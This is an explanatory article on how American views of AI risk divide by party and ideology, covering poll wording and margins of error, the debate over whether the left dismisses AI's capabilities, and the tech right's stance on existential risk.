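# Political polarisation over AI risk, and whether one side is more optimistic

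## What counts as optimism about AI, and how polls measure it

Political polarisation over artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people's views of the technology, especially its dangers, divide by party or ideology. Most of the polling and argument on the subject comes from the United States, where AI had become an election issue by the autumn of 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, figured in major races before the midterm elections, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, opposed slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage.

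The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), a partnership between the news agency and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. Democrats, the party of the American left, therefore look more worried than Republicans, the party of the right. Yet some commentators accuse the left of not taking AI seriously, as in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* and The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*. That charge is hard to reconcile with the poll, because people do not usually worry about the speed of something they think is a gimmick.

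Both observations can be true, because "taking AI seriously" can mean expecting it to be powerful or expecting it to do harm.

### How powerful, and how good

AI optimism is the expectation that AI will on balance do good, however powerful it becomes. Capability scepticism is doubt that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what their makers say. Someone can hold either view without the other. Ango, in *AI speculation*, puts them on separate axes, one running from "AI bad" to "AI good" and the other showing how far away or close AGI is (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas).

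Everyday talk about "doomers" and "optimists" confuses optimism about powerful AI with doubt that it will arrive. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, complained that most people in the cheerful camp are not optimists about AI, because they doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is coming. They hold the same opinions about AI that they held about crypto or social media. Some expect to make money from it and some worry about monopolies, but they expect AI to be just another product cycle.

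People can differ on how powerful AI will be and on whether its effects will be good, which gives four outlooks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to be very powerful and its effects to be good. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and he looks forward to the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also expects AI to be very powerful, but he thinks a superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The Week (2024) quoted that warning and then called Yudkowsky an "AI skeptic", which confuses the two questions, since hardly anyone is more convinced of AI's power.

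The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expects good effects from a more ordinary technology. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* recounts a public debate on AI risk in which LeCun presented AI as a tool for solving problems and its dangers as technical issues that engineers can resolve. One commenter on that post compared his position to the view that aeroplanes carry risks and people will handle them. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote the book *The AI Con* together, expect AI to have little power and bad effects. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they predict that AI will not replace people's jobs but will make those jobs much worse.

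The grid simplifies people's views. According to Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, compare it to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian visions. Electricity was a major invention, so "ordinary" here can describe a very powerful technology. Views about benefit are also often conditional. Yglesias points out that an unregulated electricity market would kill people, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

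People can answer "too fast" for different reasons. Yudkowsky presumably would, and so might a reader of Bender and Hanna who thinks that employers are forcing a bad product on their staff. Someone who believes in AI's benefits might too, since, as Fortune notes, leaders of some frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown that autumn. A high "too fast" figure among Democrats is therefore compatible with plenty of scepticism about AI's capabilities on the left. Also, AP-NORC interviewed ordinary adults, while the commentators' accusation is aimed mostly at writers and academics.

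### Everyday harms and catastrophic risk

People worry about both everyday harms and catastrophic risk from AI. Everyday harms are already present or near, such as job loss, false information, surveillance, energy costs and the unpaid use of creative work. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, lists misinformation, deepfakes, labour displacement and environmental damage among the "here-and-now harms". Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

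People who doubt AI's capabilities can still be deeply worried about its everyday harms. Melanie Mitchell, who argued on LeCun's side in the same debate, questioned whether AI could become an existential threat in the near term and said that job losses and disinformation were the risks that mattered most. But two people who tell a pollster that they worry about jobs may disagree completely about what AI can do. One may fear mass unemployment because they think AI can do the work, while the other may share Bender and Hanna's concern that it can't do the work properly and that managers will use it anyway.

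Some harms that worry voters have little to do with AI's capabilities. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% who named job loss. Someone can resent a data centre for raising their power bill without having an opinion about superintelligence.

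Respondents also mix the two kinds of worry. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the September poll, first raised job loss, picturing self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. A single question about "concern" would not distinguish these worries, but researchers can ask about each separately. The questionnaire in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, has one statement on widespread job displacement, another on existential threats to humanity, and a separate set on benefits.

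### Party, leaners and ideology

American pollsters commonly sort people by party, meaning whether they identify as Republicans or Democrats. Many Americans call themselves independents, and pollsters commonly ask them whether they lean towards one party. Pew Research Center (2026), a large non-partisan polling organisation, groups Democrats with "Democratic-leaning independents", and does the same for Republicans. The party subgroup sizes in AP-NORC's April poll (AP-NORC, 2026) also include these leaners, leaving only 516 of 2,596 respondents outside both parties. Other pollsters count leaners as independents. Leaners may hold weaker party views, so this choice can change the size of a gap between the parties, and polls that treat leaners differently are not strictly comparable.

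Ideology is where people place themselves from left to right. A typical question, as in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), offers seven options from "very conservative" to "very liberal", plus "not sure". ("Liberal" in American usage means left of centre, not in favour of free markets.) Party and ideology overlap heavily. Balara (2025) reported that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, Democrats and liberals were each more likely to support a slower pace for AI, while Republicans and conservatives were more likely to favour forging ahead. But some Democrats are conservative and some Republicans are moderate, so a finding about one measure may not hold for the other.

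Each party is also a coalition, and its factions matter at least as much as the party label on AI. Among Republicans, the populist right distrusts large technology companies and other elites. Its best-known voice is Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist. The technology-industry right is made up of investors, founders and officials who want AI built quickly. It includes accelerationists, who believe that AI should advance as fast as possible and that delay is the greater danger. Transformer counts accelerationists among the influences on the Trump administration and describes Bannon's wing as "anti-tech".

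On the other side, the liberal centre is the mainstream of the Democratic Party, which is comfortable with markets and inclined to regulate them. It includes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on a platform that emphasised AI regulation. The socialist left wants a much larger public role in the economy. Its leading figures, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, proposed an "AI Data Center Moratorium Act", which Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* treats as part of a wider AI populism. Sanders does not doubt AI's capabilities. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) quotes him calling AI a "revolutionary technology" in support of a plan to give the public half of the largest AI companies.

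A party average combines these factions, so it doesn't show how divided the party is. The 54% of Republicans who say "too fast" could come from a party of mildly uneasy people or from one in which Bannon's admirers outnumber the accelerationists.

### Reading a party gap

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer. On the September question it is 76 minus 54, or 22 points. The gap does not show how common an answer is within each party, and here more than half of each party gives the same one.

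Part of such a gap could be due to chance, because pollsters interview only a sample and every figure depends somewhat on who gets picked. A margin of error of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that about 95 of 100 repeats of the survey would land within 3 points of the true value (Pew Research Center, *5 key things to know about the margin of error*). AP-NORC's September margin of 2.9 points applies to results for the whole sample, such as the 64% of all adults who said "too fast". The margin for a gap between parties is larger, because each party's subsample is smaller and the gap combines the errors of both.

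Doubling the published margin, a common rule of thumb, does not work here either. That rule suits two candidates in one race, where one's gain is largely the other's loss. Democrats and Republicans are different respondents, so their errors are independent. For independent samples, Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, adds the two variances. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, treats two groups within one survey as the same sort of problem and allows for a design effect. The standard error of the gap is then:

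SE = √[ d × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of each party giving the answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed in each party. Pollsters count some respondents for more than others to make the sample resemble the population, and the design effect, d, measures how much precision this weighting loses. In Langer Research's example, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 would be without weighting. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

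The September poll's design effect, d, can be estimated from its published margin of error of 2.9 points, assuming that margin includes the design effect. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) states that the July survey's margin does. A simple random sample of 2,140 would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or 2.12 points, so d is (2.9/2.12)², or about 1.87.

The party sizes need an assumption too, since Labow's summary gives only the total. (The pollsters' professional association recommends otherwise: AAPOR's *Measuring Sub Group Preferences* (2022) urges journalists to state the number of respondents in each subgroup.) In AP-NORC's April poll 46% of respondents were Democrats and 34% Republicans, leaners included. The same shares of 2,140 would be about 988 Democrats and 727 Republicans. Then:

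- Democrats: 1.87 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 988 ≈ 0.00035
- Republicans: 1.87 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 727 ≈ 0.00064
- Standard error: √0.00099 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 3.1 ≈ 6.2 points

The gap is 22 points with a margin of error of about 6, so the true figure probably lies between 16 and 28. The assumed party sizes have little effect on that margin. The June results in AP-NORC (2026) had a rather different mix, with 1,706 Democrats and 878 Republicans among 3,040 adults, and those proportions would raise the margin only to 6.3 points.

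Smaller gaps between the parties are more sensitive to how the margin of error is calculated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 45% of 654 Democrats and 38% of 510 Republicans surveyed in February and March 2026 expected AI's effects to be negative. The margin of error on that 7-point gap is 5.7 points without a design effect, so the gap looks real, but a design effect of 1.5 raises the margin to 7.0 points and makes the result borderline.

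### What the wording does

Four surveys from 2026 tried to measure whether Americans are hopeful about AI, each with a different question. The effect of wording is harder to allow for than sampling error, which a formula can estimate. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey that asked about AI's effect on the country over the next decade. YouGov, polling for The Economist, asked explicitly about optimism, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). NBC News asked registered voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, according to The Washington Times (2026).

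| Survey | Hopeful answer | "Equal" answer | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Annenberg, February–March | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| YouGov, May | 25% | none reported | 51% |
| NBC News, February–March | 34% | none reported | 57% |

The hopeful share nearly quadruples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the worried share changes much less. This is probably because mildly hopeful people choose "equally" when a poll offers it. The comparison cannot prove this, because the questions differ in other ways and NBC interviewed only registered voters. Still, someone could cite Pew to argue that almost nobody likes AI, or NBC to argue that a third of voters do.

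A middle option distorts the party gap only if one party chooses it more than the other. In Annenberg's results, 32% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans chose it, so it does not explain the gap there. The subject of the question matters more. Pew found the parties nearly level on its concern question in June 2025, at 50% and 51% (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026), while AP-NORC found a 22-point gap a year later on a question about speed. The difference may reflect both a change in opinion and the change in question. In June 2026, Pew also found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats said American leadership in AI is important (Pew Research Center, 2026), but a person can want their country to lead in AI while dreading the technology.

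None of the four questions in the table asks how powerful AI will be. A survey in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closer. Fewer than 30% of Americans surveyed thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, can operate in the public's best interest. But people might disagree with that because they think the systems are too weak or because they think the owners are too greedy. Until pollsters ask directly how powerful people expect AI to be, they will keep counting Yudkowsky's followers and Bender's together.

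## The claim that the left dismisses AI

The claim that the left dismisses AI rests mostly on published writing, because pollsters seldom ask how powerful people expect AI to become. The fullest version of the claim is an essay Dan Kagan-Kans wrote in February 2026 for Transformer, a newsletter about AI. He grants that people on the left have good reasons to dislike AI, but argues that left-wing writers have persuaded themselves the technology is fake and so have little to offer on what to do if it is real.

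### The charge

Kagan-Kans quotes four left-leaning American magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which give similar accounts of how large language models work. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers begin by training them to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *The Nation* compares a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's, and *The New Republic* says that chatbots predict words and cannot think. The technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and a social media post making a similar point drew more than 70,000 likes.

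Much of this scepticism comes from academics, above all Emily Bender. Kagan-Kans attributes academic scepticism partly to which researchers stayed in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately gone to industry, in part because they need a lot of computing power. Those who remained were more sceptical on average. Peer review is also slow, so by the time academics publish a finding about a model, companies may have replaced it. Kagan-Kans thinks the split between industry and academia has probably made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical, and that people on the left listen only to the academics.

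This is plausible, but the evidence is a couple of interviews. Two of the people he presents as taking AI seriously, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, are academics themselves. Mollick's case is better evidence of social pressure. He announced that he would post less on Bluesky, a social network popular with the left, because talking about AI there was so fraught. A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him off the earth too.

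Kagan-Kans compares the result to conservative dismissal of climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how its molecules absorb infrared radiation. He thinks "It only predicts the next word" is just as poor a guide to how large AI's effects will be. The comparison works for that inference but less well for the politics, because conservatives who doubted climate change mostly opposed regulating emissions, while left-wing critics of AI mostly want to regulate AI companies. Much of the argument about AI also concerns what it will do next, which nobody can measure yet.

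Others had already made parts of the case. Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X in 2025 that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. OpenAI benefits when people take its technology seriously. Ross Douthat, the conservative who wrote the New York Times column on the left's AI politics, complains of progressives who call AI useless while warning that fascists and plutocrats will oppress the world with it. He objects at least as much to the left's lack of a programme, and wants it to decide whether to defend jobs that AI could do more cheaply or to let them go and tax the proceeds. He is also grateful to some of those who dismiss AI, because they often seem to be defending the idea that human beings are special.

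In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is a mere pattern-matcher, and that it won't change the economy much. He finds them in mainstream outlets such as The New Yorker, The New York Times and the broadcaster NPR. Kagan-Kans names The New Yorker and The New York Times as exceptions, more open-minded than the left-wing magazines, so the critics disagree about who dismisses AI. Mounk's third category also includes economists who expect modest effects on employment, a view that people of any politics can hold.

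Some people on the left make the accusation too. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a post about an article in the American socialist magazine, argues that the left largely isn't engaging seriously with AI and is giving up a chance to shape it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly agrees with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that anyone who works on the left side of AI policy has to admit that many colleagues think chatbots merely trick people into seeing intelligence. This is probably the best evidence for the charge, since Bracy knows these groups well and has no obvious reason to disparage them.

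### The stochastic parrots argument

The academic argument is more careful than "spicy autocomplete". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out to show that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between expressions and what speakers want to communicate with them:

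M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A language model, in the paper's sense, is a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains an enormous number of expressions but no intents, so it could not learn from that data which intents go with which expressions.

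They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, he gets away with telling her it's a cool idea, because B used to reply like that to similar messages and A supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has. The octopus cannot help, because he has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

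Bender and Koller say explicitly that listening for longer would make no difference, because more text is only more form. Their claim is one of principle, so better performance cannot refute it. If a model starts to give excellent answers, someone who accepts the argument can reply that the model has got better at form and that its readers, like A, are supplying the meaning.

Bender and Koller consider a case of this kind, in which researchers had begun to build translation systems using only separate collections of text in each language, without any examples of translated text. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. The second interpretation protects their argument, but if a machine can translate accurately without understanding,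 translators cannot judge from its lack of understanding whether their jobs are safe.

In their paper, Bender and Koller predicted that a sensitive enough test would expose a system trained only on linguistic form. When they put the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now handle questions like that easily, but they are no longer quite the systems that the paper describes, because developers train them on more than raw text. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from extra information of the right kind, such as photographs paired with text, or computer code paired with tests of what it should do.

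In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a reply in The Argument to Tyler Austin Harper's article in The Atlantic, Kelsey Piper explains what has changed in how language models are trained. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it to follow instructions, then reward it for accurate answers and for answers that satisfy users. Piper asked a copy of GPT-2 that had been through only the first stage who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with invented history, as though the question were a fragment of a textbook.

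GPT-2 differs from current models in size as well as in later training, so the demonstration mixes the effects of the two. One reader objected that chatbots still work by predicting one piece of text at a time, and that the later training only shifts the predictions. That is right about the mechanism, but the later training brings in people's judgements about which answers are good. Applying the 2020 argument to ChatGPT requires showing that those judgements carry no information about meaning, and the magazine passages that Kagan-Kans quotes contain no argument for this.

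Gita Jackson disagrees with Kagan-Kans in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Kagan-Kans had argued that next-word prediction stops being simple once a model has done it trillions of times, because the model probably has to build up representations of the world to do it well. Jackson replies that doing maths billions of times is still just maths, and that Kagan-Kans's essay gives no evidence for the representations. The second point is fair, but the first is a weak argument, since a single brain cell is fairly simple too. Jackson also cites chatbots' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". This well-known failing of earlier models is weak evidence about reasoning, because it came partly from their receiving text in chunks instead of letters.

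Mounk thinks that pattern-matching may make chatbots more like people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated millions of possible continuations, whereas a language model picks a move that fits the patterns in the games it was trained on, which is closer to how a grandmaster plays. This analogy wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that meaning requires contact with the world. Academics do not treat the matter as settled. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, calls Bender and Koller's paper controversial and recommends that students engage with the natural counter-arguments.

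The phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a later paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without any reference to meaning. Most of the paper, however, is about the harms of building and using these models. They cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They warn that text from the internet over-represents people who already dominate public life, and that companies collect more of it than anyone can document. They also worry that nobody is accountable for what a model writes. In one case they recount, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned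 his "good morning" into "attack them".

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google probably helped the paper's reputation on the left. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. Readers who already distrusted large companies could see the paper as something Google had tried to suppress.

Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, focuses more on money. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Kagan-Kans answers that a con does not explain why ordinary people took up ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology, or why AI companies' revenues have grown five- to tenfold a year. He does think the suspicion is understandable. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told him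 that the technology industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that newcomers hear executives warn that AI might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that the executives don't believe their own warnings. These are good reasons to distrust AI companies, but they don't settle how well AI works.

### Critiques that need AI to be weak

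Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, gave the best-known reply to Kagan-Kans. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant (2026) argues that left-liberal criticism has driven much of the public's concern about AI. His examples are about what managers will do with AI, what data centres consume, and how companies took artists' work to train their models. Hardly any of this criticism depends on whether a chatbot understands what it writes. His argument does not require AI to be useless either, and in a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, he accepted that it is useful and can write code.

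Left-wing critiques vary a good deal in how far they rely on AI being weak:

| Critique | Does it need AI to be weak? |
|---|---|
| AI is a con, and investors will eventually notice | Yes |
| Employers will replace staff with something worse | Partly: the AI has to be worse than the staff |
| Data centres waste power and water | Partly: "waste" depends on what people get in return |
| Companies trained AI on creative work without consent or pay | No |
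| Models repeat the prejudices in their training text | No |
| Students use chatbots before they have learned to write | No, and better chatbots make it worse |

Kagan-Kans finds the second critique the hardest to take seriously. He says left-wing writers think that bosses want to replace workers and also that bosses are too foolish to manage it. But the two beliefs are compatible, since a manager may trust a sales pitch or accept worse service because it is cheaper. Doctorow predicts that companies will fire productive people, install AI that works badly, and then be unable to rehire those people when the AI goes. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, introduces an interview with Merchant by suggesting that even a mediocre technology can transform society. If AI does the jobs properly, though, this critique would have to shift to mass unemployment and who gets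 the profits.

The environmental critique of AI can depend on a judgement of what AI can do. When the *n+1* editors call AI wasteful, they are comparing the resources it uses with how little they think it produces. A reader who thinks that AI will speed up medical research will weigh those resources against a larger benefit. Opponents of a particular data centre, however, can ignore AI's abilities.

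Bender's own work contains both sorts of critique. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that extremists could use a language model to fill message boards with fake sympathisers and draw in recruits. This is a danger only if the model writes convincingly. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender (2026) urged them to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour practices, which are objections that hold even if she is wrong about meaning.

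A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay made a similar point about universities. The historian wrote that humanities scholars mostly worry that students can now skip the work that would have taught them to think, rather than about whether chatbots can do what their makers say. The historian had often heard colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but thought they said it to cope with a problem they could not solve.

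Bracy thinks the dispute about capability matters less than either side supposes, because AI is already changing society whether or not it ever matches human intelligence. She still thinks that dismissing AI hurts the left politically. People are asking what it means to be human when machines can imitate them, and in her view the left can't offer a persuasive answer if it has already decided that the machines are unimportant. When the left does take AI seriously, she adds, it tends to talk about corporate power and "algorithmic bias", phrases that don't engage most people.

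### The forecast that progress would stall

The *n+1* passage that Kagan-Kans quotes comes from an autumn 2025 editorial, which Truthdig reprinted as *Large Language Muddle*. Readers can now check the editorial's forecast that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's rapid improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, and it disappointed some people outside the left too. *The AI bubble will pop, intelligence won't* (2025), a commentary in the business magazine Fortune, said that GPT-5 "landed with a shrug" because ever-larger models were bringing diminishing returns.

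AI progress continued after the editorial. Within weeks, as Kagan-Kans points out, companies released three stronger models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and AI systems kept improving quickly through 2026. Piper gives two everyday examples from that year. She asked Anthropic's Claude, in a few sentences of plain English, to find an old model without the later training and install it on her laptop, and it did so within five minutes. Claude was also helping her modify a video game. They had added three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed the problem.

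These are one user's anecdotes. A reader replied that an Anthropic model had added a feature to a software project but left bugs that took so long to find that, at best, it saved no time. Complaints like this are a reason to doubt the grander promises about AI, but they don't show that the forecast was right, since a tool can be unreliable and still be improving quickly.

If an AI bubble burst, that would confirm only the financial half of the editors' forecast. Mounk notes that the internet went on to transform the economy after the dot-com crash of 2000, and Kagan-Kans accepts that AI companies could crash too.

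The editorial is also less dismissive than those sentences suggest. The editors expect machine-written text to become harder to detect as long as the systems keep improving, and they list copywriters, translators and illustrators among the workers AI threatens with mass unemployment. They ask magazines to refuse machine-written work, teachers to bring back in-class writing and one-to-one tuition, and writers to seek protections like those Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023, which bar studios from replacing them with AI or making them use it. Kagan-Kans is therefore unfair to call their forecast a "call to non-action". People who share the editors' values could support all of these proposals without believing that progress would stall.

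### Who counts as the left

Kagan-Kans draws on four magazines, a few well-known writers and some social media posts, which are a thin sample of a political movement. He chose the passages to illustrate his point and did not count how many articles in the same magazines disagree. For contrast, he also chose more open-minded passages from conservative magazines such as *Commentary* and *American Affairs*. Researchers have compared liberal and conservative media more systematically. The essay's one statistical comparison is that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. The gap might reflect dismissal, but people also avoid tools they dislike or don't need.

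Occupation may explain some of the dismissal that looks ideological. Piper's impression is that socialists mostly think AI is hype, except for those who analyse data for a living. She finds journalists and sociologists scornful too, while programmers and economists are impressed because they have watched AI do things they know are hard. If so, left-wing magazines might be dismissive partly because of their writers' occupations. Piper offers no figures, so this is only a hypothesis.

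The claim is mostly wrong about politicians, as Kagan-Kans acknowledges. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in The Guardian that Congress was discussing AI far too little given how fast it was advancing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do and he doesn't hear them dismiss it. Kagan-Kans treats Sanders as an isolated figure on the left, but Bracy also credits Senator Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, a former cabinet secretary, with thoughtful essays on AI and human dignity. Polls also show that many Democratic voters are worried about AI.

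Merchant would go further and say that the left is winning. He points to polls in which more Americans are concerned than enthusiastic about AI, state laws that restrict it, and support for the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters. Local campaigns against data centres are his most measurable example. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025.

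But these are not simply victories for the left. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) that opposition to data centres doesn't follow party lines, and they worry that it distracts people from the power AI companies are accumulating. Bracy gives much of the credit for the shift in public opinion to the industry's own bad behaviour, and Merchant concedes that AI executives have done a lot to frighten people.

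Merchant and Kagan-Kans are also partly arguing about different things. Merchant mostly discusses everyday harms, where left-wing groups have detailed demands and some success. Kagan-Kans wants the left to also work on responses to much more powerful AI, such as a universal basic income or treaties to slow a race to superintelligence. Campaigners can stop a data centre without having a view on either policy. Merchant suspects that critics who accuse the left of ignorance may be trying to change the subject. He describes Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter, referring to a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of effort into catastrophic AI risk. Even if he is right about the motive, there would still be a gap in left-wing thinking about much more powerful AI.

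The left is divided even where it agrees that AI matters. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes a split between centrist Democrats and progressives over data centres. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul and Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, worked together on the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but they still had to reconcile different approaches to AI. The Jacobin writer's post describes a "vitriolic" debate between people who worry about extinction and their critics, many of whom want to keep the focus on present harms.

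Kagan-Kans and Jackson also disagree about whether the left should want AI at all. Kagan-Kans admires Aaron Bastani, a British socialist whose 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagines automation freeing people from toil. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told Kagan-Kans that the left should be the first to use AI, because it wants a state that delivers good public services. Jackson answers that Bastani himself does not seem keen on generative AI, and that Silicon Valley has promised people less work before, but companies such as Uber left them working more. Jackson would prefer a fast train network, which would benefit working people more obviously.

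## The claim that AI optimists on the right dismiss the risks

Critics accuse the technology-industry right of dismissing AI's dangers while believing in its power, which they accuse the left of doubting. They say accelerationists, investors and Trump administration officials call worried people "doomers" and ask who is paying them, without explaining why the worry is mistaken.

An optimist who explains why a particular disaster is unlikely is rejecting the risk without dismissing it, even if the explanation is weak. Optimists' texts vary a good deal in how much they engage with the arguments for risk, sometimes within one person's work.

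### Labels and motives

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known statement of accelerationism, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects an "intelligence takeoff", so he doesn't doubt its power. But he treats "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", as one of many names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also claims that the people who hold these ideas suffer from ressentiment, a bitterness that gives them mistaken values.

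The manifesto contains no argument that people could control a machine much cleverer than they are. It comes closest when it states the belief that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

404 Media, a technology news site, accused Andreessen of arguing against a strawman, since nearly everyone likes technology in the abstract. The criticism fits AI risk well, because many people who fear extinction also expect enormous benefits from AI that stays under control. According to the encyclopaedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen's essay with counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

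Andreessen wrote in 2023 that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing. He later came to support Trump, and the New York Times reported that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led him to do so.

Vice President JD Vance passed over the question of control more politely at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Journal quotes his best-known line, that nobody will win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025). The danger he discussed at length was hostile states using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). That is a specific risk, but unlike the risk of losing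 control of AI, it gives America a reason to build faster rather than slow down.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March 2026, has claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

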